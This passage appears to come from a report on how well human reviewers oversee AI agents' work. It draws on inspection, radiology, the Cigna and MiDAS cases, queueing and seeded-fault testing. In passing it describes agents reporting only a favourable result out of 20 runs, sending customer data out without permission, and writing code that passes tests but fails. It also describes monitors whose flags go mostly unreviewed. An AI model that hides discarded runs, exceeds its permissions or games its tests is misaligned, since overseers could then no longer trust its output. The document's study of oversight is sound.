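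## Reviewing the finished output

If nobody stops a run, a person can still review what it produced before anyone relies on it. This reviewer sees the result but not the work that led to it. In a finished report, she can find a wrong total or a conclusion that the figures don't support, but the report won't show her that the agent sent customer data to an outside service while writing it.

### What a finished output can hide

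Ding and colleagues point out that a finished paper by an AI system may rest on a weak method chosen for comparison, an invented citation, or a result picked from many attempts. A careful reader can look up the citation and question the comparison, but can't see the discarded attempts. Suppose an agent tests a useless method 20 times, and each test has a 5% chance of making it look effective. The chance that at least one test makes it look effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the agent reports only that test, the paper looks just like one about a method that works. Publishing the code wouldn't reveal the other 19 tests. In Ding and colleagues' survey, 83% of the research systems came with code, but far fewer came with records of their runs.

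| Fault | Can a reader find it in the output? | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| A total that doesn't match its column | Yes | The output |
| An invented citation | Yes, by looking it up | The cited journal |
| The best of 20 runs presented as the only one | No | The log of all runs |
| Customer data sent to an outside service | No | The network log |
| The belief that only closed accounts lack a renewal date | Only if she remembers the lifetime subscriptions | The customer database |

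Some unauthorised actions show up in the output. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a human reviewer rejected a code contribution that an agent had made without permission.

### How many visible faults inspectors miss

Researchers have measured how well people inspect manufactured goods since the early twentieth century. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014) summarises Judi See's 2012 review of this work for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Error rates of 20% to 30% were common. Inspectors missed defects more often than they rejected sound items, and no defect was found by every inspector.

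*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) traces the 20–30% range for inspection errors to a 1975 publication by Drury and Fox. Error rates as low as 1 in 1,000 apply mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. The paper adds that the engineers who design a product often write its inspection procedure too, wrongly assuming that inspectors will be 100% accurate.

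*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports See's later test of 82 working inspectors on precision parts for nuclear weapons, where a missed defect could be very serious. The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. If one part in 20 were defective, only about 11% of the parts they rejected would be defective. In the preliminary results, accuracy ranged from roughly 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect, so a good average can hide a type that inspectors rarely find.

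Inspecting foil is a different task from reading code or a financial report, so these rates don't carry over directly. But a company that has never measured how many errors its reviewers miss has little reason to expect them to catch nearly all of them.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target such as a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

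*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) looked for the same effect among radiologists. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Cancer was still rare, at about 1% of screenings, up from about 0.3%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, knowing they were in a study, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

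The clinic and the session differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on them. False alarms were also somewhat less common in the clinic than in the session (20% versus 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. This pattern would be expected if people need stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see.

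A company that improves its AI pipeline may therefore find that its reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining faults. Suppose a reviewer catches 88% of faults when one change in ten is faulty, and 70% when one in a hundred is. The improvement is still worthwhile, because the share of all changes that are faulty and pass review falls from 1.2% to 0.3%. But a designer who assumed the catch rate would stay at 88% would predict 0.12%, less than half the actual figure.

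The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory to reduce misses. Making people respond more slowly didn't help, nor did having two people search together. The only method that worked was mixing in bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer, but this also increased false alarms. In another laboratory experiment, people who had a chance to correct their last answer caught many of their own misses, which suggests that they had seen the target but responded too quickly. A review tool could easily offer the same chance by letting a reviewer withdraw an approval before the next stage starts.

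### Whether a second checker helps

Two reviewers can catch more errors than one, but often fewer than their individual catch rates suggest. European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. A meta-analysis found that the second reading detected 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women screened. Since such programmes might find five or six cancers per 1,000, doubling the reading work increases detection by perhaps a tenth, which can still be worthwhile for a disease this serious.

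The benefit of a second reviewer can disappear if that person already knows the first reviewer's answer. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine to children in an Australian hospital. When the rules required a double check, a second nurse nearly always took part but checked independently only about 1% of the time. In most of the other cases, the second nurse knew what the first had concluded, and these checks did not reduce errors compared with one nurse checking alone. Because the study was observational, this result could reflect nurses taking more care over riskier doses. Even so, a second signature on a release is weak evidence that a second person checked the change independently.

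Calling in a second person only for doubtful items takes less work than reviewing everything twice, but it depends on knowing which items are doubtful. In See's experiment, inspectors rated their confidence in each decision, and another inspector re-examined the parts rated low or medium. See concluded that this was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve accuracy, although early results had suggested it might help. One likely reason is that the second inspector never sees the first one's confident mistakes. Routing items for review by an AI system's confidence has the same weakness.

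### When the AI answers first

When a person reviews AI output, the system has already given its answer. In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

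| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. That could mean calling healthy women back for tests.

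If the radiologists had copied all 40 suggestions, they would have got 28 right, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced group would get about 62% right and the very experienced group about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists would therefore have done better by copying, because they accepted many of the wrong suggestions and changed some of the right ones.

The researchers chose the errors, and a tool that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust in a real clinic. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how these radiologists would have done without suggestions. But a more reliable tool wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because people would have less reason to look for errors.

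In the largest summary of its kind, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together performed the same task. The combination usually beat people working alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

Adding AI improved on people's results where the people outperformed the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. There is less evidence for the gains because only a small share of the experiments involved creative tasks.

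A plausible explanation is that people can tell when the AI's advice is bad only if they are good at the task themselves. If so, a company should be wary of having someone review work the system does better than they do, unless they have information the system lacks. The averages cover experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, which used older AI systems and many different experimental designs, so they don't predict how well any particular arrangement will work. They also measure accuracy, which is only one reason to have a person make a decision.

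### An arrangement that worked: the MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial shows that the design of the arrangement matters a great deal. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by an AI system called Transpara. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers screening found in each group.

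With AI support, each mammogram went through these steps:

1. Transpara gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read it if the score was 9 or lower, and two did if it was 10. About 7% got two readings.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but Transpara's marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden.
4. At the end of the reading, the radiologist turned the marks on and looked again.
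5. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These include cancers the screening missed and cancers that grew afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years to count these cancers.

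| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases" and 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference is 11 cases and could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and the results showed this.

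AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. The next screening would probably have found some of the remaining 65 anyway, and finding these early may make treatment easier. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would be unnecessary. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be treated unnecessarily, but longer follow-up would help to show whether the extra cancers included harmless ones.

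The arrangement differed from the 2023 experiment in several ways that probably helped. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so someone could still find a cancer that Transpara had confidently given a low score. The AI only determined whether there was a second reading. In the earlier example of 1,000 software changes, by contrast, nobody reviewed the changes the system was confident about.

The radiologists also formed a view before they saw the marks, but they did see the score, which Hernström and colleagues intended to influence them. A high score meant that cancer was more likely, which should make them search harder, and a low score should make them less likely to call a healthy woman back. The score partly counters the tendency to miss rare targets because it separates out a small group in which cancer is less rare. But a wrong score could also mislead them.

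The radiologists didn't defer to Transpara, the AI system. It flagged 1.2% of mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 mammograms a year.

The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so we can't tell how much each part contributed. It had no AI-only group, so it doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues' finding about the better of humans or AI alone. It also used only one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Other arrangements have had smaller effects. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, cites a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection was about the same (4% higher). In a Korean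 study that gave AI support to a single reader, detection was 13.8% higher. The review advises against averaging the three results because the studies addressed different questions.

### Decisions about people

Reviewers of decisions about jobs, loans or benefits may never find out that they approved a bad decision, whereas cancer screening programmes eventually learn which women had the disease. Some faults are also invisible in any single case. A recommendation to reject one applicant can look reasonable even if the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

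The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers correct this kind of discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's recommendations, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

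With the fair system, participants' decisions were less biased by gender, but their own biases still influenced what they decided. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. Guidance might help with motives, but a reviewer who sees one file at a time would still have trouble noticing a pattern across files.

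Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rare comparison of real decisions with and without human involvement. Between 2013 and 2015, it used a system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud, often without staff reviewing the accusation. The agency demanded repayment and added penalties of up to four times the sum. It later reviewed the cases and found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those where staff had some involvement.

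The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved. But the agency hadn't assigned cases to staff at random, so the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the fraud accusations (44%) were wrong. These percentages cover only people whom the agency accused, so they don't show how much real fraud it missed.

One of MiDAS's faults resembled the mistake in the deletion pipeline. The system sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who had worked for six weeks and then lost their job appeared to have been earning while they claimed benefits. Staff who saw only the result would see a plausible case of fraud, but the employer's weekly pay records would have shown that there was no fraud.

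### Code that an agent wrote

Software reviewers have an advantage over the staff in Michigan because they can run the code. Even so, the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found agents' code hard to review, because they hadn't written it and so understood it less well. One wanted to make a very small change, such as a different font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" working out where to make it. Another compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting.

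Fixing a mistake creates more to review, because an agent asked to correct one fault may also change code that was fine. Developers therefore felt they had to read everything again. If a change is 400 lines long and needs three rounds of corrections, a reviewer who rereads all of it after each round reads about 1,600 lines. By the last round, she may be tempted to check only the line she complained about. A tool that shows exactly what changed since her last review would save her much of this work.

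Many developers relied on test results instead. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the tests captured everything the designers wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. This is close to how Anthropic's agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but ordinary tests are weaker than Lean because they cover only some of the situations a program will encounter. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents' code that passes its tests and still doesn't work.

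Passing tests are useful evidence, and a reviewer can estimate how strong that evidence is. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are faulty, and all the sound changes pass the tests, but so do 40% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 900 sound ones and 40 faulty ones pass, so about 4% of the changes that pass are faulty. The tests have caught more than half of the faults, probably the easier ones to spot. The remaining faults are rarer and harder to find, and the perfect test results suggest to the reviewer that there are none.

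Tests may prove even less if the agent that wrote the code also wrote them, as in the deletion pipeline. Some developers in the interviews gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when the answers matched. This helps if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents that read the same misleading database could easily agree that an account without a renewal date must be closed.

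There is less evidence on how many faults people catch in agents' code than on how they review it, though success at finding silent defects varied widely in *Looks Fine to Me*. Many people who review the code thoroughly still approve the agent's actions without close attention.

The MASAI trial suggests an approach that a software company could try, although nobody has shown that it works for code. The review tool could hide the agent's summary and test results until the reviewer has written down what the code change should do and how she would check it. For the deletion, she might decide to compare the number of records the code selects with the number of closed accounts.

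## Workload, time and skill of the reviewers

A reviewer who writes down her own check before looking at an agent's answer needs time to do so. Whether she has it depends on her utilisation, the share of her available time that reviews take up:

utilisation = items arriving × minutes per review ÷ reviewer minutes available.

If eight changes arrive each hour and each takes six minutes to review, the work fills 48 minutes of every 60, or 80%.

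Reviewers have less time for reviews than the length of their working day suggests. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, but 45 minutes of breaks and two hours of meetings leave a reviewer with 315. If she has 50 reviews that take six minutes each, she needs 300 minutes, so her utilisation is 95%. Dividing by the full day would give only 63%. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. The same increase would leave this reviewer with 291 minutes and raise her utilisation to 103%. Her backlog would then grow for as long as work kept arriving at the same rate.

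### How long work waits

Items also wait when utilisation is below 100%, because they don't arrive evenly. For a single reviewer, the simplest queueing model gives

average wait = minutes per review × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation).

If reviews average six minutes and a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, items wait an average of 24 minutes (6 × 0.80 ÷ 0.20). If the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 114 minutes. Going from eight items an hour to nine and a half therefore adds 19% to the work but makes the wait almost five times as long.

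The model assumes that items arrive at random at a steady average rate, that the reviewer takes them in order, and that many reviews are short and a few are long. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long. Waits can be much longer if the pipeline delivers work in batches. When agents finish 20 changes overnight, the last one waits 114 minutes the next morning, even if the reviewer has nothing to do in the afternoon.

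The model also assumes that the reviewer works at the same speed however long the queue is. Real reviewers may speed up, which is one of four ways to deal with a growing queue.

| Choice | Utilisation | Average wait | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing (9.5 items an hour) | 95% | 114 minutes | Slow releases |
| Slow the pipeline to 8 items an hour | 80% | 24 minutes | 16% less output |
| Add a second reviewer | 48% each | Under 2 minutes | Another salary |
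| Review only 8 of the 9.5 items | 80% | 24 minutes | 16% of items go out unchecked |
| Cut each review to 5 minutes | 79% | 19 minutes | A lower catch rate |

Reviewing fewer items does the least damage if the company can tell which ones are safe to skip. Shortening each review by one minute removes most of the wait, but reviewers may miss more faults. If 5% of items are faulty and the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the share of items that are faulty and get through doubles from 1% to 2%. The company will notice the shorter queue long before the extra faults. Reviews can also get shallower without anyone deciding on it, whereas a manager has to decide to slow the pipeline, hire someone or skip items.

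### Reviewing more code

AI agents can increase both the number of items to review and the time each review takes. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic produced more code per person as agents spread through the company. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, conducted in August and September 2026, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. If a reviewer receives six changes an hour and spends six minutes on each, a change waits an average of 9 minutes before she starts reviewing it. If both figures rise by a quarter, the share of her time spent reviewing rises from 60% to 94%, and the average wait rises to almost two hours.

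In the same survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate. Large changes were difficult to review for 55%, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both a reduced workload and this level of demand.

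These are opinions, so they don't show how long changes wait or how many faults get through. Developers can also misjudge how much time they save. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, although their tasks had taken 19% longer. Tools have improved greatly since then, but a company should still measure review time directly rather than ask people to estimate it.

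Reviews may also get shallower where agents do more. In the survey, developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. They may have had good reasons to trust their agents, and the survey can't show which habit came first.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

When reviewers have far more cases than they can read, they may sign off on decisions without reading them, as reportedly happened at Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx software compared each procedure with a list of diagnoses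 that justified it and flagged claims that didn't match. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

Doctors need 100 hours to deny 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each. Spending six minutes on each claim would take 30,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 94 doctors. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period. Six-minute reviews would have taken her 12,100 hours, about 38 times what a full-time employee works in two months. An auditor could have worked out from the number of denials and doctors alone that nobody was reading the files.

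Careful review would also have defeated the system's purpose. Former executives told PropublicA that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been less expensive to pay claims for cheap procedures. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated in a presentation that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If a proper review by a doctor had cost $200, Cigna would have lost money on each denial.

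Cigna disputes this account. In July 2023, it described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Cigna's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* adds that the software automatically approved 94% of the claims it checked, that the review happened after treatment and so denied nobody care, and that medical directors had no incentive to deny claims. It also states that the software only matched codes and used no AI. The case is therefore evidence about human sign-off on an automated decision rather than about how well AI judges claims.

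Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed but dismissed the claim that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients argue that California law requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide what is medically necessary. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors could work efficiently because they relied on evidence-based coverage policies. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the court had set the trial for November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

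Cigna's argument about efficiency has some force. If the list of diagnoses is complete, a claim that doesn't match it should be denied, and reading the patient's file wouldn't change the decision. But then the doctor's signature isn't a check on the software. The list could also be wrong about a patient. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test had found one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and judged the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. One case can't show how often this happened, but it shows that the file could contain information the codes lacked.

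### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Giving reviewers enough time for each review is little use if they can no longer do the work they are judging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors' unaided performance declined after they had worked with AI. This 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

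All 19 doctors were experienced. The fall was probably not due to chance alone, and its plausible range was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study was observational, so the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later months may have differed from the earlier ones, and detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, also urges caution about the result.

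A later trial in Norway did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
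|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting level (the inexperienced group's comparison was adjusted for differences between patients). Some loss of skill is still possible, because the experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything between a fall of about five points and a rise of about two. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

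The situations also differed. In Norway, the doctors completed a whole phase without AI, while in Poland they did some procedures without it at a time when AI was in routine use. Switching between working with and without AI might make people less attentive without reducing their underlying skill. Neither study lasted long enough to show what years of AI use would do. Together, the studies give companies reason to test for lost skill, but they don't establish how large or common the loss is.

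New developers may never acquire the skills that experienced developers risk losing, and Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of plant operators. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and that its hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy relative to technical expertise. That may suit the present work well, but people usually learn to judge code partly by writing it, so a company that hires few juniors will have to find its future reviewers elsewhere or train them deliberately.

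### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent often has to pursue a goal while supervising the agent, which produces more output than anyone can read, so she starts to rely on shortcuts. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at looking for evidence and questioning conclusions, so her judgment weakens and she relies on the shortcuts more.

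Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewer fatigue could also harm the AI system itself. Developers often train and evaluate systems on signals such as user approval. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. Faults would then be harder for the next reviewer to notice. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and doesn't demonstrate it in a real system.

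Their evidence for the first part is a mix of research on automation and overreliance, an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, and complaints posted online by people who supervise agents. Much of it concerns people who let AI do a task for them, not people who check what AI has done. Someone who reviews code carefully all day might even get better at finding faults. The argument is most convincing for people who both delegate tasks to AI and check its work, as many developers do, and for reviewers who mostly click "approve".

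The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, often as part of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their doubt is plausible, but the Norwegian doctors' results are a reason not to treat decline as inevitable.

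### Breaks, practice and deliberate friction

Mitchell and colleagues propose a range of remedies but test none of them in their paper. Most of the support for each remedy comes from research on other tasks.

| Measure | Example for a software reviewer | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks and shifts | An hour of review at most, then other work | Detection fell during long watches in laboratory studies, which don't give the best length for a code review |
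| Rotation | Alternating between reviewing and writing code | In one simulation, people who had been making decisions took over from failed automation faster |
| Practice without AI | Writing one change a week by hand | The colonoscopy studies disagree about the loss, and neither tested a remedy |
| Training in critical evaluation | Exercises with fluent but wrong output | Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, but experience isn't the same as a course |
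| Deliberate friction | Recording her own view before seeing the agent's | Swedish radiologists first read mammograms with the AI's marks hidden, but the trial tested the whole arrangement |

Friction helps only if it makes the reviewer think about the item. In Wolfe and colleagues' visual searches, making people respond more slowly didn't reduce misses, so greying out a button for ten seconds may achieve nothing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers questions, such as what assumption their approval rests on. For the faulty deletion, an honest reviewer would answer that they were assuming only closed accounts lack a renewal date, and could then check this. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may like a system less if it reduces their overreliance. A company that judges its review tool by user satisfaction could therefore remove the features that reduce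 overreliance.

All these measures take reviewing time. Suppose a reviewer is at 80% utilisation and her company has her spend one day in five writing code without AI. Her reviewing time falls by a fifth, her utilisation reaches 100%, and the queue starts to grow. If she stays at 80% but writing down her own view adds a minute to each six-minute review, the average wait rises from 24 minutes to 98. A company that wants rested and practised reviewers has to hire more of them, send them less work, or reserve the extra steps for the few items that could do serious harm.

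Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 51% of the developers in their study worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Developers may well give this up first when they are under pressure to deliver, so a company that depends on their skills should schedule time for it.

### Who pays for a delay and who pays for a missed fault

Suppose ten more minutes of review per deletion would cost a business $100 in delay and catch one extra fault in every hundred deletions, saving $50,000 per fault. The extra review would save an average of $500 per deletion, so a company that bears the cost of both the delays and the faults should spend the extra time.

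The reviewer may see it differently, because every review causes a delay that same day, and everyone knows who is holding up the release. In 99 cases out of 100, she finds nothing. A missed fault may turn up months later, when the planner, the coder and the tester share the blame, and the customers bear most of the harm. If her manager also counts how many reviews she completes, working carefully makes her look slow. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled, and ProPublica describes no matching score for accuracy. This doesn't prove that the scorecard made anyone rush.

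The same problem can affect a whole organisation. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Even if every denial of a $350 claim were wrong and every appeal succeeded, reversals would cost the payer an average of $17.50 per denial. Others, such as the patient or the clinic, would bear the remaining $332.50. A payer that considered only its own costs would never spend $200 on a proper review, however often the software was wrong. Cigna says the savings went to its clients, mainly employers, and that clinics in its network should not bill patients for denied claims. That changes who gains and who loses, but those who could have paid for a better review still had little financial reason to do so.

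Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume, rewarding good oversight, and separating the reviewer's job from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. The details of the incentives matter because punishing only missed faults gives reviewers a reason to reject anything doubtful, and paying them for every rejection will lead to false alarms.

A company could also make the team that runs the agents pay for the reviewers and for any faults that get through. That team would then see that doubling the pipeline's output doubles the cost of checking it, and would have a reason to slow the pipeline or hire another reviewer before the queue grew too long.

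## Testing whether the oversight works

A company that wants to charge a team for the faults that get past review must first count those faults, and its routine figures won't help much. For example, the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts could come from careful reviewers approving sound work or from careless reviewers. Override rates have the same weakness.

Complete logs are also weak evidence that oversight works. If a log shows that someone approved a deletion after four seconds on the page, that suggests she didn't read it, but four minutes wouldn't show that she would have noticed a fault. Logs can at least show how much work nobody looked at. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them.

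A company could instead count the defects that turn up later. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies track defects in AI-generated research by severity, the kind of human review they had passed, and how long they took to find. They expect this to take more effort than any of their other oversight metrics. The count would also miss defects nobody has found yet, so a company that rarely looked for them would appear to have few.

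Testers can avoid that problem by planting known errors, called seeded faults, in the work to see whether reviewers find them. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to measure the share of seeded faults that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. Companies can't get this number from published research, which Dhanorkar and colleagues say consists mostly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

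### Running a seeded test

1. Decide which faults matter. For the deletion pipeline, these might be deleting active customers, exposing their data, and charging people who have left. Past incidents make good models.
2. Plant realistic faults safely. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgment in science, starts from an independently verified answer and introduces one known error. A tester could do the same with a sound code change. The release stage needs a hard limit that blocks every planted change, so that a missed one can't reach customers.
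3. Keep reviewers unaware of which items are tests. They can know that the company runs tests, but the planted items should arrive in the normal queue at random times and look like the rest. Some verified sound items should go in too, to measure false alarms.
4. Measure the catch rate and false alarm rate at each stage and at different times in a shift.
5. Try the same faults on the person alone, the automated check alone, and both together.

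The measured catch rate depends on where the tester plants the faults. Suppose an automated filter passes 60% of faults on to a reviewer, who catches 80% of those she sees. A tester who plants faults directly in her queue will measure a catch rate of 80%, but one who plants them before the filter will measure 48%, which is the rate for the filter and reviewer together.

Detection can also decline during a shift, which an average over the shift can hide. In a seeded test of this kind, Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security, cites a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. Yet *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from the University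 of Basel, notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

*Known Good, Known Bad* also compares results under neutral instructions with results under an explicit instruction to audit. The same comparison could help a company find out why its human reviewers miss faults. If a reviewer catches 30% of faults normally and 80% when told to expect one, she probably needs more time or fewer items. If she catches 30% either way, she needs better information or training.

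Tests of oversight should measure separately whether reviewers notice a fault and whether they act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a trial with errors planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, but they revised their own ratings at similar rates after seeing planted errors (21%) and correct outputs (17%). Similarly, a reviewer in a release pipeline might write "this looks odd" and still approve the change.

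The automated check has to be tested under its normal working conditions. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial drafts with planted errors and could look up a limited number of figures in the original statement. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Each result comes from only 25 faulty drafts, but a company that tested its check with nine lookups and then ran it with one would clearly overestimate how many errors it catches.

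Testing the person alone, the automated check alone and the two together shows what each adds. In Anthropic's test, people added almost nothing to auto mode. The comparison should also measure how much work people have to do. Wang and colleagues cite a measurement of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

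### How much a small test can show

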